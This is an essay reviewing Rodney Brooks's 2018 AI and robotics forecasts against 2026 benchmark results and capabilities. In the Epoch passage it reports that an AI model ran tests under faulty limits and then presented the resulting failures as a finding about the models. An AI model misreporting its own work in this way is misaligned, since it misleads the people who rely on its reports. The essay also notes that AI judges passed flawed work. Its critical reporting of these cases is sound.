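One of the projects resembles a small part of SLP's job. The client supplies a scanned plan of a home, photographs and measurements, and wants an accurate floor plan, furniture layouts and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. Fable 5 did best of the three models that the Center for AI Safety compared in mid-2026, but not well enough for a client to accept the work as finished. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was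 crude and misshapen. An insurer who asks SLP for a model of patient flow would run a serious risk of being misled in the same way, by a convincing chart that has nothing to do with the ward.

AI judges did not reliably catch faulty work. An automated judge that the Center had tuned on earlier models passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.25%. Catching the false bathroom required opening the 3D file and looking around in it, and the judge, like the agents it was judging, was weak at using such software.

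The same tests produced a more encouraging result for SLP. Agents were no less successful on projects that had taken people longer, so the size of a dialysis ward may not by itself make planning one too hard for them. Larger projects can still bring other difficulties. The College Fix reports that every agent in a Berkeley test, including Fable 5, scored zero on the hardest tier of professional tasks, which require deep expertise and reliable work over a long period. Fable 5.2 is much stronger, but doing these tasks well would take a large improvement on zero.

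A bigger reservation is that the briefs are narrower than a real profession. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) review the Remote Labor Index and two similar tests, including GDPval, OpenAI's collection of realistic job tasks, which took hundreds of experts to build (Epoch AI, *How close is AI to taking my job?*, 2026). They expect progress on such tests to track real usefulness. But they point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even high scores would not mean that AI could do a whole digital profession. Brooks deliberately made the dialysis brief neither well defined nor self-contained.

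The November results on AA-Briefcase, a test of knowledge work, offer a small hint that meeting all the written requirements is not quite the same as doing the better job. Fable 5.2 met the requirements more often than Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5.5, but Opus 5.5 ranked slightly higher when the test compared their work head to head, by 1,800 points to 1,785, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026). The gap is too small to support a firm conclusion.

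The research institute Epoch AI tried agents on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models met 65% of the points on which Epoch would judge an employee. They count this as failure because an employee would have had to redo such work. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the models it was testing to so little text that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A planner could make a similar mistake with a ward simulation, reporting that no patients wait when a fault has kept any from arriving. Epoch dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. In a November follow-up, *How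 good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of six models met the employee standard.

### Checkable answers and open-ended work

These failures look odd because laying out a waiting room seems easier than what AI systems did elsewhere in 2026. They solved open problems in mathematics, some of them famous. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists two open problems in the physics of black holes that its new model solved, three working electronic devices that it designed from scratch, and a computer-checked version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took 30 hours.

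But mathematical proofs are easier to test than waiting rooms. A proof checker, a program that accepts only valid steps, can reject a million bad proofs with very little computation. An AI system can therefore make a million attempts, and its developers can train it on those that succeed. An electronic device takes longer to test, but someone can still build it and switch it on. Dialysis wards can't be tested on the same scale as proofs, because nobody can open a million of them to find out which designs make people miserable.

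Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Their main evidence is an experiment that Kapoor and Narayanan helped to run, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each paper. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original papers' authors scored the agents' papers two and one out of six and rejected both.

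The agents' failures would matter a great deal in a planner. They dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half the money unspent. AI reviewers told them about many of the faults that human graders later found, but the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the study. If an insurer points out that a stretcher can't get round a corner, SLP needs to move the wall rather than just note the problem.

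Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the trials with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. Two papers are still a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written what they were reading, and they may have preferred their own answers. Better models have come out since.

The Remote Labor Index is the best evidence that the chasm is not growing everywhere. No program can reliably mark its projects, yet the top score rose from 15.8% to 41.3% within months. Agents can evidently improve quickly at work that only people can judge, at least when clients have written down what they want. They have done worse when they must decide for themselves what a good result would be, as in the research trials and some of Epoch's tasks. This tentatively suggests that the incomplete brief is a greater obstacle for SLP than the lack of an automatic marker, though the tests differ in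 many other ways.

Software can check much of a ward plan. It can measure corridors, compare the layout with the fire code and count the sessions patients would miss in a thousand simulated storms. SLP should therefore benefit from AI's progress on problems whose answers can be checked this way. Finding out whether the ward feels calm, or whether the nurses still follow its procedures after a year, will take time and require evidence from the people in the ward.

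Ordinary benchmarks are poorly suited to testing SLP. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue that benchmarks favour tasks that can be specified precisely and graded automatically, and so can both overstate and understate what AI does in use. The trial with unpublished papers is a better model. A hospital team that has planned a new kind of clinic, but hasn't yet published anything about it, could give an AI planner the original brief, the same documents and the same chance to question doctors and patients. Nurses, patients and an insurer could then examine both plans without knowing which was the AI's, which would remove one weakness of the research trials. They could also tell both planners that the budget has been cut by a tenth and a snowstorm is coming, then ask what would happen to the evening patients.

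## Brooks's list of missing abilities and his dated forecasts

Part III of Brooks's essay lists seven abilities that an ECW or SLP would need and that AI hardly had in 2018: perceiving the world, handling objects, reading a book, diagnosing and repairing things, relating behaviour to maps, programming, and bonding with people. AI has since gained some of these almost completely and others hardly at all, in a different order from the one Brooks expected.

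Brooks's example of poor perception was a stop sign that a car's vision system misclassified as a 45 mph speed limit sign because it had a few pieces of black and white tape on it. Current models read signs and describe photographs far better, though images altered to fool them are harder. To show what reading requires, he borrowed questions from Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus of New York University, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. Writers leave out the answers because they expect every reader to know them. Chatbots now answer these questions easily and can discuss a whole book, although Brooks thought the methods of 2018 were unlikely to produce these abilities.

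Robot hands have lagged badly, as the care robots show. The gripper Brooks programmed at Stanford in 1977 and the one his company sold in 2017 each had two fingers that slid together and apart. He points out that a person with a cheap plastic reach-grabber is more dexterous than any robot hand in history. This fits awkwardly with his later emphasis on touch, because the grabber's tips have no sense of touch. The example suggests that much of human dexterity is knowing how to move, though the user does feel some force through the handle.

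For diagnosis, Brooks wanted a household robot to notice that the toilet won't flush and call someone to fix it. He knew of no robot that would realise the roof had blown off its house. A chatbot can often identify a household fault from a photograph, but it needs a person to take one. Repairs are further off. Brooks imagined ECW taking delivery of IKEA furniture, finding the instructions and assembling it in a house no researcher had ever seen. In late 2026, no family could rely on a robot to do all that.

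Brooks thought the map ability was the closest of the seven to being achieved. The Elder Care Worker needs it to decide where an old man can walk, and the Services Logistics Planner needs it to simulate its ward. AI agents can already write such simulations, but Brooks says no laboratory has yet shown a robot finding its way around an ordinary cluttered home.

Brooks was least sure about bonding. His student Cynthia Breazeal built Kismet, a robot head that reacted to tone of voice, understood no English and spoke in nonsense syllables. A volunteer who knew none of this took turns talking with it and showed it his watch. Kismet looked at the watch because he had moved his hand in front of its eyes and tapped the watch face. People now grow attached to chatbots too, but if so little can engage a person, attachment is weak evidence of the mutual empathy Brooks was asking about.

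### The unlabelled routine

Brooks said he was having "a little fun" with the topic of programming, but he was seriously disputing the fear that AI will make itself ever smarter by rewriting its own code. He judged that AI able to read, debug and write programs was "not even in the same galaxy" as the AI of 2018.

To show why, he wrote a short routine in the programming language C and replaced all its informative names with single letters. The routine reverses a linked list, a chain of items in a computer's memory in which each item holds the address of the next. It repeats four steps until it reaches the end of the chain:

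`e=(a*)*c, *c=(a)d, d=c, c=e`

Here `c` is the current item, `d` is the front of the reversed part, and `a` is a type of data that Brooks left undefined. The first step copies the next item's address into `e` so that the program doesn't lose it. The second replaces that address in the current item with `d`, which makes the item point backwards. The third makes the current item the new front of the reversed part, and the fourth moves on to the next item. A chain of three items changes like this:

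| | Reversed part | Still to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Start | nothing | A → B → C |
| After A | A | B → C |
| After B | B → A | C |
| After C | C → B → A | nothing |

Brooks sent the routine to two colleagues who were used to reading other people's code. One guessed a definition for `a`, ran the routine, crashed it repeatedly and concluded that it was stepping through a linked list. The other studied it, noticed that `e` was only a temporary store, guessed that the routine reversed a list and checked the guess on paper. When Brooks restored the names, both found the code straightforward. He concluded that programmers get much of a program's meaning from names and comments, which computers ignore.

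He then tried to interpret an unfamiliar routine from his own computer, and guaranteed that no AI of the day could match what he worked out in a few minutes. The routine puts text encodings in order. He got most of it right, but wrongly concluded that encodings with one byte per character always come first. The routine puts Unicode first, as its opening comment says, and Unicode has far too many characters to number with one byte.

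Brooks thought nobody was close to building an AI that understood either version of his list routine. He reasoned, sensibly, that such an AI would be so useful that every programmer would already have it. By late 2026 programmers did have it, and AI wrote most of the code at the leading laboratories. Decrypt reported in October 2026, in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, although people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Brooks's belief that nobody was close is the clearest error in his essay.

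Brooks has partly acknowledged the change. In his January 2026 scorecard, he recalls asking ChatGPT for help adapting a compiler to Apple's M1 chip and getting convincing instructions that used functions that didn't exist. He adds that newer coding assistants have made "real progress", but calls programming a narrow use. In 2018 he had used programming to illustrate human intelligence, because programmers rely on spatial models and imagine what their code will do. He could still argue that AI gets the same results by some narrower means, but he would have to show what the AI is missing.

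### The MIT degree

Brooks was also "supremely confident" that AI would need more than fifty years to fulfil MIT's degree requirements, which means 2068 at the earliest. He pointed out that a program by James Slagle had beaten MIT undergraduates on a freshman calculus exam in 1961, but no AI had come close to earning a degree in the 57 years since.

Slagle's program was a good reason not to read too much into one exam, but it did only calculus. A single current model can take exams in nearly every subject, and AI has solved open problems that defeated professional mathematicians. The forecast remains formally open because nobody has put an AI through the entire MIT degree, which also includes laboratory work and, as Brooks jokes, a swimming test. He was probably wrong by decades about the written coursework, but the physical requirements may still make his forecast for the whole degree correct.

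### When human-level AI might arrive

In Part I, Brooks guesses that human-level AI will take a hundred years or more, then says it may take two hundred or five hundred. He compares it with other problems that have taken a long time. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and physicists first detected them in 2015, using a method Rainer Weiss had sketched in 1967. For more than sixty years, people had predicted that controlled fusion was forty years away, and chemistry took millennia to develop. These cases show that hard problems can take a very long time, but Brooks picked slow examples, and he gives no way to tell in advance which problems will be slow.

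For his 2018 book *Architects of Intelligence*, the writer Martin Ford asked leading AI researchers when there would be a 50% chance of AGI. Brooks answered 2200, which he called "just a guess". Eighteen people gave a year, and the average was 2099. The earliest was 2029, from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and the latest was Brooks's. In May 2019, Brooks wrote in *AGI Has Been Delayed* that he wished he had said 2300, the year he was by then using in his talks.

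The same post also argues that AGI can't arrive before self-driving cars, because AGI would be able to drive. Chris Urmson, who once led Google's self-driving project, expected driverless cars to join the roads over the next 30 to 50 years, so the post concludes that AGI must be at least that far away.

The first step holds if AGI has to include driving. But Urmson's figure was largely about how long the cars would take to spread. A reader quoted him as expecting small deployments within five years, and Brooks replied that those cars would work only in limited areas, so they wouldn't match a human driver. That is a fair reply about what those cars could do, but a laboratory could build a machine that drives as well as a person decades before most of the cars on the road were replaced.

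### The table of January 2018

Six months before the essay, Brooks (2018), in *My Dated Predictions*, had published forecasts on self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050, when he will be 95. He used three labels. NET means no earlier than a given year, BY means by a given year, and NIML means "not in my lifetime", or not before 2050. These are the entries closest to ECW:

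| Forecast | Date |
|---|---|
| Robot that gives the elderly physical help with several tasks | NET 2028 |
| Robot that can get around almost any US home | Laboratory demonstration NET 2026, expensive product NET 2030, affordable product NET 2035 |
| Dexterous robot hands, generally available | NET 2030, BY 2040 |
| Robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | NET 2048 |
| Robot that understands people's existence as a six-year-old does | NIML |

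The table has no entry for ECW. The robot in the first row would help with washing or getting out of bed, but it wouldn't need to judge whether to keep Rodney's secrets. ECW needs the social understanding of an eight-year-old. Brooks doesn't expect a robot to have even a six-year-old's before 2050, so he implicitly dates ECW to the second half of the century.

A NET date is easy to misread. Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence* (2018) reported that Brooks expected machines to be only as smart as a mouse by 2029. His table gives NET 2030 for a mouse-level system, which means he ruled it out before 2030 but didn't predict when it would arrive. In 2018 a reader objected that dog-level intelligence should come before dexterous hands, because it did in evolution. Brooks replied that he had used NET dates for both, so in a sense he hadn't put them in order.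 But he had also given hands a latest date of 2040, eight years before his earliest date for dog-level intelligence.

### Why he expects everything to take so long

Brooks (2017), in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, had already set out seven mistakes he thinks forecasters make. They overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. They treat future technology as magic with no limits, and infer competence from performance. They use words such as "learn" that cover many different abilities, assume that exponential growth will continue, and imagine a new machine arriving in an otherwise unchanged world, as in a Hollywood film. They also underestimate how long people take to adopt new technology.

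The dated forecasts rely heavily on the seventh. Brooks's example is IPv6, a system of internet addresses that engineers had defined by 1996 because the old one was going to run out. In 2014, 99% of traffic still used the old system. Brooks makes his forecasts by asking how much of a technology already exists. If nobody has demonstrated it even in a laboratory, he considers it a long, long way off. If it is already in wide use and needs only gradual improvement, he thinks it may come fairly soon. He admits that this method would have predicted universal adoption of IPv6 by about 2010. He told Ford that a product usually takes thirty years from its first laboratory demonstration.

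AI programming fits this rule poorly. In 2018 Brooks knew of no system that could understand his list routine, and within eight years such systems were everyday products. He could count from about 1960 instead, when the artificial neurons in these systems originated, but he knew about those neurons in 2018 and still thought AI programming was very far off. The rule is much better at explaining the past than at forecasting, because it depends on which old idea turns out to have mattered.

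Brooks's *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, from August 2026, separates four processes that he says people confuse. Turning a research idea into a solid laboratory demonstration takes ten to twenty years, and sometimes much longer. Hype can appear within months. In mid-2025 he saw no advertisements for AI agents on San Francisco's buses, and a year later nearly every AI advertisement on them was about agents. Deployment at scale typically takes twenty years or more for software, and longer for hardware. He heard a talk about a self-driving car on a German motorway in 1987, and he considers Waymo's roughly 4,000 licensed robotaxis in San Francisco tiny in scale. Reshaping the economy takes more than fifty years of continuous deployment.

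In his 2019 argument about driving, Brooks made the kind of jump he warns against here, inferring what AI can do from how fast cars spread. When a reader suggested that the cycles were getting shorter, Brooks said that people always think their own time is special. That explains why someone might wrongly believe the cycles are shortening, but it isn't evidence that they have stayed the same length. Chatbots gained hundreds of millions of users within about two years of ChatGPT's release. Businesses may still take decades to reorganise around them, as Brooks expects, but initial adoption was much faster than his figure for software suggests.

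His time scales are a better guide to ECW than to SLP, because a company can copy a working planning program at almost no cost, while somebody has to build, deliver and repair every care robot.

In his most recent essay, *Does until it doesn't and doesn't until it does* (8 November 2026), Brooks is less certain about what current methods can do. He credits neural networks and reinforcement learning with "tremendous success after success" but compares them with steam power. Steam engines began pumping water out of coal mines in 1712, later drove factories, trains and ships, and stopped being the best answer to new problems around 1900, when engineers were turning to cars and aircraft. Brooks says that machine learning may reach its limits in the same way, that nobody knows when, and that researchers should start on its successors now because those will take decades. The advice is sensible,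 but the comparison does little to support his late dates for AGI. Steam lasted nearly two centuries, so by analogy an 80-year-old technology could have another century of success ahead of it.

### Marking his own work

In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (July 2026), Brooks declared the elder-care forecast correct eighteen months early. He said no robot would do several of the tasks by 2028 because nobody had a demonstration that worked "again and again" for even one. Given the mixed results with mannequins, he is very probably right. He also said he had been "way too optimistic" in 2018 to hope that research funders would respond to the coming shortage of carers.

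But this forecast was easy to get right. NET 2028 is correct if the event first happens in 2028 or any later year, or if it never happens. Of the six forecasts about robots in his AI table, only the one about hands has a latest date, and Brooks wrote "I hope!" beside it. He doesn't always use NET literally, either. In the same post he says that his 2030 and 2035 dates for home robots are "in real danger" because nobody has demonstrated one. Slow progress can't make a NET forecast wrong, so he seems to be treating those dates as his actual expectations. Read the same way, his elder care forecast would be too optimistic, and he partly concedes this when he adds that the real date is "much, much further away".

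A NET forecast is informative when other people expect the event sooner. Brooks said electric cars would not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027, and he recalls some people taking great offence at his pessimism. The share in 2025 was below 8.5%. Many companies were also promising self-driving cars by 2022, while he gave much later dates for most robotaxi services. Brooks took a real risk of being wrong with these forecasts, and they have done well.

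Michael Hiltzik (2024), in *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?*, a *Los Angeles Times* column, judged that Brooks's predictions had "held up very well". His assessment is not very independent, because he mostly follows Brooks's own scorecard. In a 2026 column, however, he asked Waymo about Brooks's claim that its cars aren't truly driverless because staff advise them remotely in confusing situations. Waymo replied that the onboard software always controls the car and that people only help it choose between options.

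The dispute matters because Brooks now has a scoring category, "hemming and hawing", for things that seem to have arrived earlier than he forecast but are not what their makers promised. The distinction is reasonable, since remote helpers do change what a company has achieved, but it also lets Brooks decide after the event that an apparent miss doesn't count. A commenter in a Hacker News discussion, *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), complained that Brooks's bar for self-driving was so vague that probably nothing Waymo did could clear it. To his credit, Brooks has since loosened the bar. He now accepts that Waymo's service could prove wrong his forecast that no such service would reach fifty large US cities before 2028, though he still expects to be right.

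Another commenter wanted Brooks to use an independent forecasting platform, which would have prevented one small discrepancy. Brooks says he has never changed the text of his forecasts, but the original post dates the first restricted driverless taxi service to NET 2022, while the July 2026 table gives NET 2021. This looks like a copying error and probably changes no verdict.

Brooks's most disputable success is his forecast that a "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He counts large language models, which took off in 2023, as that next big thing. But they are a form of deep learning, and Brooks himself describes them as built on deep learning networks. He told a reader in 2018 that he didn't expect deep learning to go away, only that something else would become the new "poster child" for AI, and on that reading he was right. However, he also told Ford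 that something would replace deep learning, which hasn't happened.

Brooks's general defence is that he forecasts how fast research, hype, deployment and economic change proceed, not what people will invent. He says that overall he has been a little too optimistic. That is a fair description of the table, where his record on machines and their adoption is good. But the scorecard covers only the table, so it omits some of his worst judgements, most of them about what software could learn to do. These include his claims about programming and the MIT degree, and his warning in January 2024 that another AI winter, a collapse in enthusiasm and funding, might be imminent, though none had come by late 2026.

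Brooks has also made five new predictions for the years to 2036. The one most relevant to ECW is that robots' deployable dexterity will remain "pathetic compared to human hands". He adds that dexterity may improve markedly and still be pathetic, which makes the prediction hard to prove wrong. Naming a few tasks now, such as buttoning a frail man's shirt without hurting him, would let others judge in 2036 whether he was right.
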